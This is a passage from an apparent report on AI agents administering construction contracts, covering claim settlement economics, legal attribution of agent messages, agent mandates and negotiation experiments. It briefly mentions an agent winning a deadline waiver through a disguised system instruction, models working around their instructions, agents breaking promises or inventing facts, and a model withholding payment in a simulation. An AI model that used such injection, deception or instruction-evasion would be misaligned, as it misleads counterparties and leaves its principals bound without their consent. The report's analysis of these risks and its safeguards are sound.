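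Experiments on international crises are an even weaker guide. Rivera and colleagues ran some in 2024 with models that are now out of date. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests newer models in seven nuclear crisis scenarios. The models choose from a ladder of 30 actions, including proposing a ceasefire and, at the top, a nuclear attack on the other side's capital. Some scenarios have a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and some give a side a reason to strike first.

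A commercial claim has little in common with a nuclear crisis. Neither side gains by striking first, a rejected claim can still end in payment a month later, and the worst outcome is usually a financial loss. Most importantly, a contractor and an employer can ask a neutral person for a binding decision, which two nuclear powers can't. A model that escalates in a nuclear crisis may be responding to the danger of losing everything, which is absent from a dispute over idle weeks.

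### When a dispute becomes cheaper to fight

Contracts deliberately let parties escalate a dispute to an adjudicator, and agents will probably make this cheaper. Preparing the case accounts for much of the cost, and an agent with the full project record could do a lot of that work. One drawback is that cheaper disputes shrink the settlement range.

In the example of the late drawing, suppose agents cut each side's costs from £40,000 to £15,000. With a 60% chance of winning, the contractor now expects £165,000 after costs, and the employer expects to lose £195,000. The settlement range shrinks from £80,000 to £30,000. The two sides now have no room to settle if the contractor rates its chances more than 10 percentage points higher than the employer does, compared with about 27 points before.

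The smallest claim worth taking to an adjudicator also falls, from about £67,000 to £25,000 with the same 60% chance of winning. Even the contractor that gave notice on day 35, with a 10% chance of winning £300,000, would gain £15,000 on average by pursuing its claim.

Agents could refer more disputes without being aggressive, because refusing to settle costs less. Whether they do depends on how much their estimates of the same claim differ. If shared records bring the two estimates within a few points, most claims should still settle.

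The adjudicator's fee typically exceeds £12,000, so nobody will refer a £2,000 claim alone. But if the employer's agent rejects 200 such claims and the contractor can argue them together, for instance as one disagreement over the final account, the dispute is worth £400,000. At a 50% success rate, the contractor would gain an average of £160,000 net by referring it, even at the old cost of £40,000.

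Adjudicators' fees might fall as well. Building's *AI-assisted adjudication nears* reports that the American Arbitration Association has launched an AI-assisted arbitrator that keeps a person in the process, and discusses whether British adjudicators could use something similar. If they charged less as a result, even smaller claims would be worth referring.

### What the disputes are about

Better administration can prevent only the disputes that poor administration would have caused. The consultancy HKA publishes CRUX, an annual analysis of the claims its staff have investigated. The October 2026 edition, *Powering through Uncertainty*, covers 2,410 projects in 122 countries with a combined value of $2.56 trillion. Design failures contributed to claims or disputes on 40.5% of the projects, and scope changes on 33.4%.

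These are shares of projects that called in a disputes consultant, so they don't measure how often ordinary projects go wrong. These projects are also worth more than $1 billion on average. Several causes can apply to one project, so the percentages shouldn't be added together.

According to Consulting.us' *Main drivers of construction claims declining, finds HKA report* (2025), the previous edition found that failures in contract management and administration affected less than 9% of the projects due to finish since 2020, nearly half the earlier rate. Payment and cash flow problems still affected over 14%.

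The table lists these causes alongside what an agent could plausibly do about them. The figures for design and scope cover all years, while those for payment and administration cover only the more recent projects. The last two columns are inference.

| Cause | Share of HKA's projects | What better administration could prevent | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in design | 40.5% | Some delay, by chasing drawings before the site needs them | Wrong drawings, and designers with too much work |
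| Change in scope | 33.4% | Work done with no written instruction or agreed price | Employers changing their minds, and arguments over what the change cost |
| Payment and cash flow | Over 14% | Missed payment notices and lost invoices | Employers who can't pay or don't want to |
| Contract management and administration | Under 9% | Most late notices and missing records | Misread clauses, and managers who overrule the agent |

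An agent's early warning can't always prevent a delay, as the late drawing shows. An agent could have compared the drawing log with the programme a month beforehand and warned that the pipework crew would soon have nothing to do. If the designer was short of staff, the drawing would still have been late, but the warning might have let the contractor move the crew to other work, which would have made the claim smaller.

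Agents are more likely to prevent disputes over scope changes. If an agent prices a change within a day, the employer can see the cost while there is still time to withdraw the instruction. Most arguments about whether anyone ordered the work should also disappear, because the agent would have asked for a written order. The parties could still disagree about how much the change delayed the rest of the work, which is often the expensive part.

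Payment problems vary by region. In the latest edition, they affected 24.1% of later projects in the Middle East and 25.9% in Africa. An agent can send the right notice on time, but it can't supply money the employer doesn't have. Kimberly Reome, an accounting expert at HKA, told Construction Dive that disputes over scope and design have become less frequent while financial pressures have grown. If that continues, agents will be able to do little about a larger share of the remaining disputes.

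HKA's low figure for administration comes from disputes on very large projects, which can afford full-time contract managers. In Nazzini and Godhe's survey of British adjudication, half the respondents blamed disputes on inadequate contract administration, but British adjudications are mostly about much smaller sums, and many begin with a missed payment notice. Agents should therefore prevent a larger share of disputes on small projects than on large ones, provided that small companies get them.

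Disputes in HKA's data were already becoming less common before agents could have had much effect. On projects due to finish since 2020, the sums claimed averaged 28.4% of the budget, against about a third across the whole dataset. HKA's chief executive, Steve Culp, thinks technology may have contributed but doubts that the industry has yet absorbed the benefits of AI. Companies that adopt agents in the next few years may credit them for a fall in disputes that would have happened anyway. To measure the agents' effect, they would need to compare similar projects with and without agents, and count notices, rejected claims and referrals separately.

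## Who is bound by what an agent sends, and how can a company limit it?

A company is usually bound by what its AI agent sends, even if nobody at the company read the message first. If the employer's agent tells the contractor not to worry about the 28-day limit, the employer may lose a defence worth about £180,000. A private instruction forbidding the message is little help once the contractor has relied on what the agent said. The surest way to limit the agent is therefore to block certain messages before they are sent.

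### How a message becomes the company's own

The most detailed rules are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under this law, the parties can agree how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text describes such systems as tools with no will or legal personality.

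These rules apply to running a contract as well as signing one. The guide mentions notices, demands, changes to the contract, the use of agreed remedies and the start of a dispute procedure. None of these loses its legal effect merely because no person reviewed it. A company also can't excuse a breach just by saying it used an automated system.

American law has taken a similar approach since the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). It states that the actions of "electronic agents" bind the people who use them, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. It also anticipates that AI might one day let these programs act autonomously, and leaves courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of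 Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

The federal rule, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, also requires the agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The uniform Act leaves the details of attribution to other law. An American company can't avoid being bound by a message just because a machine sent it, but it can still argue that the machine wasn't acting for the company.

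Few courts have dealt with such arguments. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault led a cryptocurrency exchange's software to buy ether for two customers from another company's trading program at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that they were binding. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

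A German appeal court took the same view in 2026, after a clinic's chatbot described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party but allowed a further appeal. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system they used caused the harm autonomously.

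China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the promise didn't bind the chatbot's provider, as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains. The provider had warned users about errors, and there was no evidence that it used the chatbot to promise compensation. An employer that tells its contractor to send all claims to an agent would find that defence much harder to make.

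No reported decision seems to concern an AI agent's notice or waiver under a commercial contract, so this section applies general rules to new facts. In August 2026 an American appeal court called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*). The case concerned a law on computer access, and the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on that ground. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a statement on liability for AI in July 2026, but it does not cover the formation of contracts by AI, as Whittaker (2026) notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*.

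### Notices, admissions, variations and waivers

A notice is the easiest case. If the contractor's agent gives notice of the late drawing on day 20, the employer can't object merely because no person sent it. But the Model Law doesn't override a contract that requires a person to act. If the contract requires a named representative to sign notices or send them from their own account, a message from the agent's address may not count, and the contractor might learn this only after day 28.

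An admission can harm a company even if it doesn't promise payment. Suppose the employer's agent writes, in a routine reply about the programme, that the late drawing caused all three idle weeks. The employer can still dispute the claim, but it has given the contractor evidence. If that raises the contractor's chance of winning from 60% to 80%, the midpoint of the settlement range rises by £60,000, from £180,000 to £240,000. English courts generally don't let a party use concessions from genuine settlement talks against the other side, but that protection probably wouldn't cover a remark in a routine reply.

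Agreeing a variation depends more on the contract. If the contractor's agent offers the changed pipework for £95,000 and the employer's agent answers "agreed", the reply looks like the employer's acceptance of the price. But many construction contracts give the contract administrator the power to order changes. The contractor might then have an agreed price for work that nobody with the power to order it has ordered. Its agent should ask for the formal instruction before the changed work starts.

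The effect of a waiver depends on whose agent sends it. The Engineer's AI agent has no more power than the Engineer, who can't waive the FIDIC deadline. If the employer's own agent sends the same message, it counts as the employer's statement. The contractor would still have to show that the words were clear enough and, if it argues estoppel, that it relied on them.

The Model Law includes an optional rule that could protect the employer. The contractor can't rely on an automated action if the employer could not reasonably have expected it and the contractor knew, or should have known, that the employer didn't expect it. Suppose a director refuses to extend the deadline at a meeting, and the employer's agent extends it that evening. The contractor ought to suspect a mistake. It has even more reason to if its own agent obtained the waiver with a disguised system instruction, like the one that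 worked in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. The rule doesn't help if the employer's agent sends a friendly reply that the contractor has no reason to doubt. The employer might also struggle to argue that the reply was unexpected, now that developers have published examples of models working around their instructions.

### Why software is not quite like an employee

Companies can be bound by promises that their staff had no permission to make. If a company leads outsiders to believe that an employee can agree to something, the employee has apparent authority, and a private limit doesn't protect the company against someone who didn't know about it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this rule to chatbots, looking at what the business led customers to believe its chatbot could do. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) makes the same comparison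 but accepts that a chatbot can't technically be an agent in law. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* treats the software as simply an instrument through which its user acts.

The choice of theory could change the result. If the agent is like an employee, the employer can argue that nobody in such a role would have authority to waive a £300,000 deadline, so the contractor should have checked. If the agent is an instrument, the message is the employer's own, so the employer can't argue lack of authority and would have to argue mistake, which is usually harder.

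Even on the first theory, outsiders have fewer clues to an AI agent's authority. A contractor can guess that a site clerk can't settle a six-figure claim, but an agent that answers everything from drawing queries to final accounts has no obvious rank. The employer can tell the contractor in writing that its agent can't waive deadlines or admit liability, and name the people who can. A warning in small print under every message would be weaker, particularly if managers have honoured the agent's earlier concessions.

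Contract terms can also shift the risk. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, includes an option under which a company isn't bound when its system departs from the settings the company chose in accordance with the contract.

An AI agent also can't be held responsible as a person can, because it has no money or job to lose. A human agent who claims a power they don't have may have to compensate the person they misled, and an employer can discipline a careless employee. A company using an AI agent might have a claim against the vendor, but the law firm Bracewell (2026) warns that a vendor's standard terms may limit its liability to the subscription fees. The company could then recover only a few thousand pounds after a £180,000 mistake.

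### When an agent reads something that no person has seen

Many contractual deadlines depend on when a company learned something. Suppose a subcontractor's daily report records that a crew has hit an uncharted cable. The contractor's agent reads the report on 1 March, but no manager sees it until 20 March. A 28-day notice period would end on 29 March if it started when the agent read the report, or on 17 April if it started when the manager did. A notice given on 5 April would therefore be a week late if the agent's reading counts, but on time if only the manager's does.

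One argument for the earlier date is that the contractor gave the agent the job of reading site reports. If a clerk had that job, the contractor couldn't easily claim it knew nothing until the clerk's manager returned from holiday. In *Meridian* (1995), the Privy Council had to decide when an investment company knew it held enough shares to require public disclosure. A senior employee had bought them without telling the board. The judges treated the employee's knowledge as the company's, because otherwise a company could avoid disclosure by paying little attention to what its staff did. Time bars are also meant to make the contractor give early warning, which it could easily avoid doing if its agent's reading never counted.

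The argument against is that software can process a document without knowing what it says. The report had already passed through the contractor's mail server, and nobody thinks the time limit started then. A language model might read "stopped at 10, cable" among 200 other reports without connecting it to a claim. In addition, *Meridian* concerned a person, who understood what he had bought.

UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when it uses an automated system. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and the circumstances in which it deployed the system. The group left the matter to judges because the existing legal requirements vary so much.

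*Quoine* is the best-known decision on whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract, but the majority's reasoning is hard to apply to AI agents. The customers' purchases could be undone for mistake only if the seller had known about the mistake. The majority looked at what the seller's programmer had known, because the trading program always gave the same output for the same input. A language model's output can vary for the same input, and the people who built the model know nothing about a cable in Kent. Lord Mance, who dissented, asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. That test is easier to apply to an AI agent, but it leaves open when a company counts as having learned something.

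What the agent did with the report will probably matter most. If it marked the cable as a possible claim and put a date in its log, a court could easily find that the contractor was aware of the event that day. If it only indexed the report for later searches, the contractor has a better case for the later date.

Under FIDIC's form, the question may not matter much, because the period also starts when the contractor should have known. A contractor that left a report unread for 19 days would struggle to show that it could not have known. NEC4's period runs from actual awareness, so the question could decide a claim under that form. Under FIDIC, a company would gain little by keeping its agent away from site reports, and it would lose the agent's warnings.

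The same argument can help a contractor that gives notice late under FIDIC's 2017 form, because the Engineer can consider what the employer already knew. If the employer's agent had read the same daily report on 2 March, the contractor will argue that the employer knew. An employer that accepts this will find it hard to deny that the contractor also knew what its own agent had read, so each side may argue for a rule that hurts it on the next claim. Until a court decides, it is prudent to count the notice period from the day the agent first had access to the record.

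### Can a contract administrator delegate a fair assessment?

The Engineer under a FIDIC contract can't delegate a determination, even to another person, so the practical question is how much of the analysis an AI system can do before the Engineer signs.

Professional rules generally hold the individual responsible. Samsami reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* that the American Society of Civil Engineers says AI can't replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer. The model law for American engineering boards requires an engineer in charge to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and to be able to answer questions about the decisions made. An Engineer would not meet that requirement if their only explanation for a draft award of £190,000 to the contractor was that the software recommended it.

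In Britain, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) made its standard on the responsible use of AI compulsory for members and regulated firms on 9 March 2026. The standard requires them to keep registers of AI risks, though Samsami complains that it doesn't specify what a register should contain. According to Croft and Hughes (2026), in *AI*, a firm's terms of engagement must also state how far its professional indemnity insurance covers its use of AI, where that information is available. An employer who appoints a surveyor to value claims can therefore ask to see the risk register and the statement on insurance.

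A professional who uses AI carelessly may also be negligent. The UK taskforce's examples, as Whittaker reports them, include choosing an unsuitable model and failing to test its output. A professional could also be liable for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. For example, an Engineer who misses a decisive diary entry among 9,000 pages may one day have to explain why they did not use software to search them.

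Terms of appointment are beginning to cover this. Croft and Hughes see clauses that require the client's permission for "high-risk" systems, forbid consultants to put the client's data into an AI system, or make consultants fully responsible for whatever the system produces. They generally don't see outright bans on AI. They advise consultants to resist clauses that impose full responsibility and to offer reasonable skill and care instead. Bracewell suggests that contracts should state whether a person must review an AI output before a payment decision is based on it.

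A ban on entering the client's data could mean that an administrator's AI system has access to only part of the file. If it can read the contractor's claim but not the employer's correspondence about the drawing, its draft may favour one side simply because documents are missing.

The contractor also has good reason to call even a sensible result unfair if the employer supplies the administrator's AI system or the system has access to the employer's settlement limit. If the administrator's own firm produced the late drawing, an AI draft may look independent even though that firm chose the records the system used. A simple test is to run the claim again with the parties' names and roles disguised and see whether the sum changes. The administrator should also tell both parties what the system did and let them comment on the draft's reasons.

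### A mandate for the late drawing

The following rules are for either company in the example. They are inferences from the law and the experiments, because nobody has tested a full mandate on live claims.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send a protective notice within seven days of the first record of an event, without approval | A time bar ends a good claim while a draft waits for a manager | The other side receives more notices, some about events that come to nothing |
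| Let only named people admit liability or waive a deadline | A friendly sentence gives away evidence or a defence | A day or two for each such reply |
| Limit what the agent can settle alone, per claim and per month | One large mistake, or many small ones | Good offers may lapse while a manager is away |
| Block any settlement that is worse than fighting | The agent agrees to a deal that loses money | Someone must estimate the odds and revise them |
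| When the other side is late, reserve the right to object and ask a manager whether to enforce | The agent enforces every deadline, or loses one by saying nothing | A manager must put a value on the other side's cooperation |
| Log the records used, the rule applied and the person who approved | Nobody can later explain or prove what happened | The other side may obtain the log in a dispute |

A company should tell the agent its limits and also enforce them with a separate program that checks each outgoing message. If the program blocks an offer of £230,000, the contractor cannot accept it. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker, because the agent can misread or reveal it. The program can reliably catch a sum or a standard form, but it will miss some admissions, because an admission can be worded in almost any way. Building routine replies from approved sentences would reduce that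 risk, but the replies would sound stiff.

The automatic notice should name the event, the date and the clause, and reserve the right to claim. It should not blame anyone or state a sum that the contractor might later regret. Sending it within seven days leaves three weeks to correct a notice that went to the wrong address. An employer can tolerate more of these notices if the contractor explains at the start that they protect the contractor's position and don't mean a dispute is coming.

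Reserving decisions to people creates a risk under NEC4, because a £300,000 quotation could count as accepted while it waits for a Project Manager who is on leave. The agent therefore needs to alert a second person a week before each deadline, and it needs permission to send a holding reply that the contract recognises. An acknowledgement that says "we are looking into this" may not stop the time limit from running.

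Approving every offer separately would also use up the time for settling. If each approval takes two days and the employer makes six offers, the approvals take 12 of the 42 days that FIDIC's 2017 form allows for reaching agreement. It's better for a manager to approve a range once, such as any settlement up to £180,000, and review the claim again only if the agent proposes to go higher. The monthly limit matters because an agent that can settle claims of up to £10,000 without approval could settle 50 at that amount, spending £500,000, without exceeding its limit per claim.

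The check on losses depends on the estimated odds. The employer's ceiling of £220,000 assumes that the contractor has a 60% chance of winning. If the true chance is 40%, the right ceiling is £160,000, and the program would approve a £200,000 settlement that loses the employer £40,000. The agent trying to close the deal should therefore not estimate the odds. Paying a lawyer for a few hours to estimate them is cheap on a £300,000 claim, but on a £2,000 claim it would cost more than the error, so the company will have to use a standard percentage for each type of claim.

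When a notice is late, the employer's agent should first record immediately that it was late and that the employer keeps its right to object, and make sure the Engineer knows in time to object within 14 days. The agent should then calculate what the contractor's cooperation is worth (£90,000 in the earlier example with six months to go) and pass the figure to a manager. The loss check has to use that figure too, because otherwise it would start from the contractor's 10% chance of winning and block anything above £70,000.

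The mandate should also forbid the agent to mislead the other side about a deadline, and require it to answer truthfully or refer the question to a person. The employer will lose some time bars it could have enforced, but it will avoid arguments about estoppel and misrepresentation. Deceit is harder to prove because, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the developer or user must have intended the false statement or been reckless about its truth. But an employer risks being accused of recklessness if it knows its agent invents facts and leaves it running because the results are good.

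The log has the least obvious drawback, which is that a full one can help the other side. A company still has reason to keep one. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports that British regulators have warned that an agent whose reasoning nobody can explain is a liability under contract law, among other laws. But Bracewell expects lawyers to fight over alert histories and records of when people overrode a system. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a case in which a chief executive's chatbot records were used as evidence of his plans, and the court found that his company had breached its contract. An entry such as "claim is sound, reject as late" would be awkward for an employer that later says the idle weeks never happened, and it would also show the date on which the employer's agent read about them.

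A company can reasonably limit the log to facts, sources, rules and approvals, and take legal advice outside it. It shouldn't delete entries once it expects a dispute, because a court may draw worse conclusions from a missing entry than from the entry itself.

### Approvals that nobody reads

All of this assumes that the person who approves a message reads it. Samsami reviews four decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. The bias gets stronger when checking takes effort, and a claim file takes a lot of effort to check. Samsami proposes stating the reviewer's capacity as a number and comparing it with the volume of work.

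Suppose an agent drafts 40 replies a day and each takes 12 minutes to check properly, or eight hours in total. A manager with one hour can check five, so if all 40 need approval, the other 35 either go out unread or don't go out. Under the mandate above, the agent would send the routine replies itself and give the manager only the five that admit, waive or spend something. At £60 an hour over 220 working days, the manager's daily hour costs £13,200 a year. It pays for itself if it prevents one £180,000 mistake about every 13 years.

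Samsami also cites evidence that small obstacles make reviewers rely less on the machine. The company could require the manager to write down a settlement figure before seeing the agent's, or to open the diary page a claim depends on before the approval button works. It could also plant an occasional wrong draft, such as one that waives a deadline, and count how many the manager catches. The checker would have to block any planted draft the manager approves, so that it isn't sent.

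Approving a message without reading it may leave the company in a worse legal position than having no approval. Without approval, the employer can at least argue that it could not have expected its agent to waive the deadline. It can hardly argue that once a manager has clicked "approve", and the log records who clicked and that the page was open for four seconds.

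## What can the two parties agree in advance to make settlement more likely?

A mandate controls only one company's agent, and the other company can't see it. An employer that forbids its agent to mislead the contractor about deadlines gets no such promise from the contractor. Rules that both companies sign can protect both, and each agent can read them before it acts.

The best time to agree such rules is before work starts, when neither company knows which of them will miss a deadline. On day 29 the employer would probably refuse to agree them, because it would be giving up a defence worth about £180,000. Before signature, the contractor can offer a lower price in return for less risk of losing good claims, and the employer gets similar protection for its own late replies. The proposals below are inferences that nobody seems to have tested with agents, except where an experiment is described.

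### A warning before a right is lost

NEC's *Is silence deemed acceptance* explains that under NEC4, the client's silence on a notified event counts as acceptance only two weeks after the contractor sends a reminder. The reminder already gives the client a warning, but CECA point out that the contractor doesn't have to send it.

The contractor gets no such warning before its own eight weeks run out. The rules differ because a contractor waiting for a reply knows that the reply is overdue, while an employer may not know about an event until the notice arrives. Agents narrow that gap in knowledge if both can read the same site diary. The contract could then say that when an event appears in the shared diary, the employer can't rely on the time bar until seven days after it has warned the contractor. If the employer's agent saw an idle crew on day 26, it would have to mention it. The duty should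 apply whether or not an agent has read the diary entry, because otherwise an employer could escape it by keeping its agent away from the diary.

If the contractor's agent has misread the notice period, one warning could save every later notice on the project.

The parties could also keep a shared list of deadlines. When either agent enters an event, it adds the last day for giving notice, and that date stands unless the other side objects within five days. The parties would then find out in the first week that they disagree about whether the 28 days run from the date the drawing was due or the date it arrived.

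The NEC reminder is open to abuse because the contractor can send it at any time after the missed reply. An agent could save up 40 reminders and send them all on 20 December, and by 3 January the client might have accepted 40 events. To prevent this, the contract could make a reminder valid only if the contractor sends it within a week of the missed reply and states the sum at stake.

### A seven-day cure period

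A cure period gives a party that has missed a deadline extra time to correct the failure. Suppose the contract adds a seven-day cure period to the 28-day notice period, and the contractor gives notice of the late drawing on day 31. The notice is valid and the settlement range is again £140,000 to £220,000, whereas under a strict time bar the contractor's £300,000 claim would be worth almost nothing.

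The employer loses little from those three days. If the count began when the drawing was due, the drawing arrived on day 21 and the crew went back to work. Even an on-time notice on day 28 would have come too late to shorten the delay. When a delay is still going on, though, each day of earlier notice might save the employer money.

The cure period weakens the incentive to be punctual. Suppose a contractor that aims for day 28 is up to a week late with 8% of its notices and more than a week late with 2%. Under a strict bar, it loses an average of £18,000 on each claim that would otherwise settle for £180,000. With seven days' grace, it loses £3,600, so it has less reason to spend money on meeting the deadline. If it aims for day 35 instead, its average loss returns to £18,000, and the employer receives notices a week later.

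A daily charge would restore some of the incentive to give notice on time. At 1% of the claim a day, a notice three days late would cost the contractor £9,000. A contractor that planned to use the whole week would pay £21,000 each time, so its agent would have good reason to treat day 28 as the real deadline.

A recent English case shows how a company can exploit a free cure period. *Providence Building Services Limited v Hexagon Housing Association Limited* (2026) concerned a JCT contract that let the contractor, Providence, terminate if the employer, Hexagon, left a payment unpaid for 28 days after a default notice. Hexagon paid 14 days late in December 2022, within the cure period. When it missed another payment in May 2023, Providence gave notice of termination the next day, relying on a clause about repeated defaults. The UK Supreme Court said that allowing termination over two payments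 that were each a day late would be "a sledgehammer to crack a nut", and decided that Providence had no right to terminate because Hexagon had cured the first default in time.

CMS's *Supreme Court rules on termination for repeated breach under the JCT* points out that employers now know they can pay late repeatedly without risking termination under the repeated-breach clause, provided they pay within 28 days of each default notice. An agent told to keep cash as long as it safely can could easily follow that schedule. Holding a £500,000 payment for 27 extra days is worth about £3,000 at 8% annual interest, although the contractor has other remedies for late payment.

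Limiting the number of cures would prevent this. The same JCT form lets the employer terminate if the contractor repeats a breach, even if the contractor fixed it quickly the first time. A milder rule might allow each party three free cures a year and charge for any more.

### Relief when lateness did no harm

FIDIC's 2017 form has no fixed cure period, but the Engineer can excuse lateness that was "justified". *The time bar discretion in FIDIC 2017* (2021) calls this test ambiguous. A draft of the form would have let the dispute board excuse lateness where this was "fair and reasonable", but FIDIC gave the decision to the Engineer and changed the wording. The board can still review the Engineer's decision.

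The article suggests borrowing from older English cases about arbitration deadlines, in which courts asked whether a time limit caused "undue hardship". In *The Jocelyne* (1977), the court considered how late the claimant was, how much was at stake, how far the claimant was at fault, whether the other side had misled it and whether the lateness had harmed the other side. The parties could write these factors into their contract, which would help a contractor whose notice was late because the employer's agent had written that there was no hurry.

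The table compares what happens to the late-drawing claim under different rules. The last three are possible amendments, not standard terms.

| Rule | Notice on day 31 | Notice on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| FIDIC 1999 | Claim lost | Claim lost |
| FIDIC 2017 | Valid if nobody objects in time; otherwise the lateness must be justified | The same |
| Seven-day cure period | Valid | Claim lost |
| Seven-day cure period with a charge of 1% a day | Valid, less £9,000 | Claim lost |
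| Deduction for proven harm only | Valid, less any harm the employer proves | The same |

A contractor shouldn't rely too heavily on the 2017 wording. *FIDIC time bar bites* (Bull and Turner, 2026) reports that the Privy Council, in the WASA case, described it as "slightly more flexible" but still clearly a condition precedent. The Engineer also may not decide until day 168, and until then the parties have to negotiate without knowing whether the claim is time-barred. With a cure period, they would know at once.

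The 2017 procedure, with its objections and replies to objections, creates extra disputes about notices. Two agents could produce that correspondence in an afternoon. But BCLP suggest that an employer bound by the same deadlines as the contractor may hesitate to raise technical points, since the contractor could then examine the employer's own notices.

Deducting only for proven harm works reasonably well under the 1999 form when a contractor sends the details of its claim late. Charles Russell Speechlys describe a contractor that gave notice on time but sent its detailed claim late. There was no evidence that the delay had harmed the investigation, and the contractor won its whole counterclaim.

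If that rule also covered late notices, an employer's agent could abuse it by claiming every time that the employer would have withdrawn the instruction, which the contractor couldn't easily disprove. The contract could require the employer to support such a claim with a record from the time, such as one showing that it withdrew a similar instruction when it saw the price. A sensible contract might combine a cure period for the first week, where a fixed rule avoids argument, with the harm test for anything later.

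### Stopping the clock during talks

A standstill agreement pauses the deadlines on a claim while the parties negotiate. Suppose the Engineer has decided that the claim for the late drawing is worth £120,000 and the contractor has 28 days to object. On day 20 the two agents are £15,000 apart. Without a standstill, the contractor has to declare a dispute within eight days to protect itself, even though the talks are going well. A 14-day standstill moves the last day to object from day 28 to day 42.

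The best evidence that this would help agents is indirect. In the job-offer negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues ran, agents usually failed to agree when they had a limit of a few minutes, but almost always agreed when the limit was on turns instead. A standstill could therefore limit the number of offers as well as the number of days, so that talks don't end because a manager was slow to approve something.

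A party that owes money can abuse a standstill by asking for one and then making no serious offers. At 8% interest, each month of delay on £300,000 is worth £2,000 to the employer. Interest should therefore keep running, and only a named person should be able to extend the standstill. The agreement should state the new deadline for each step, because two agents may count a pause differently.

The employer itself has to agree to the standstill, since a FIDIC Engineer can't release either party from a deadline. In Britain, a standstill probably can't stop either party from going to adjudication, because the 1996 Act lets a party to a construction contract do that at any time.

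### Contracts that software enforces

The parties could also have software carry out what they agree. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests this with CT-Bench, a board game for two language-model agents. Each player moves across a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square it enters. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus five for each chip it has left; otherwise it scores nothing.

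Players can promise to pay for each other's squares later, but in the basic game they can break those promises. In other versions they first negotiate one of three contracts:

- In the *programmatic trading* contract, the players agree which squares each will pay for, and software transfers the chips. A player that can't supply a promised chip immediately scores zero.
- In the *natural-language trading* contract, the players make the same kind of deal in conversation. Before each move, a judge model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the deal covers that square.
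- In the *programmatic points* contract, a player promises up to 20 of its points to the other if it reaches the goal, and software transfers them at the end.

The researchers tested six models: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On 20 boards neither player needed help, on 20 both did, and on 40 only one did.

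Without a contract, the players broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. Programmatic trading raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with programmatic trading, but only 46% with the natural-language contract.

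The difference came from what the players did after agreeing the contracts, since the natural-language deals were no smaller and the judge model was highly accurate. The contracts usually didn't cover every chip a player needed, so the players still had to trade, but those with a natural-language contract made half as many further trades. When they refused a trade, they often said they didn't need it because of the contract. Two claims agents might make a similar mistake if they settled the money for the late drawing and then treated the three weeks' extra time as settled too.

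On the 40 unequal boards, programmatic trading mainly helped the weaker player, whose average score rose by 68%. The stronger player, which could reach the goal alone, did no better than without a contract. A main contractor with several subcontractors to choose from might therefore see no reason to sign such a contract with one of them. The points contract let the stronger player receive points in exchange for its help. When it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gained an average of 7.4 points from the deal. But software can enforce one-sided terms as reliably as fair ones, and in 39% of these contracts only one player received anything.

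Most models played each board only once per contract type, and none of them is current. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, supports the main result. It had six models play four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7% with no special rules, 59% when the same players met repeatedly and 80% when they could sign automatically enforced contracts about payments. They averaged 70% when they could hand their moves to a program that chose for them according to who else had done the same. The researchers call this program a mediator, but it doesn't help anyone negotiate.

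### Releasing money and judging fault

Software can apply a payment rule because it can check the facts the rule depends on. If the employer puts the month's money in a locked account, a program can pay the contractor the amount it claimed on the final date for payment, unless a valid pay-less notice has arrived. The contractor wouldn't need an adjudication to collect the money, and the employer couldn't hold back the last payment, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in ContractSim. Software could also lock a price that one side might later try to reopen.

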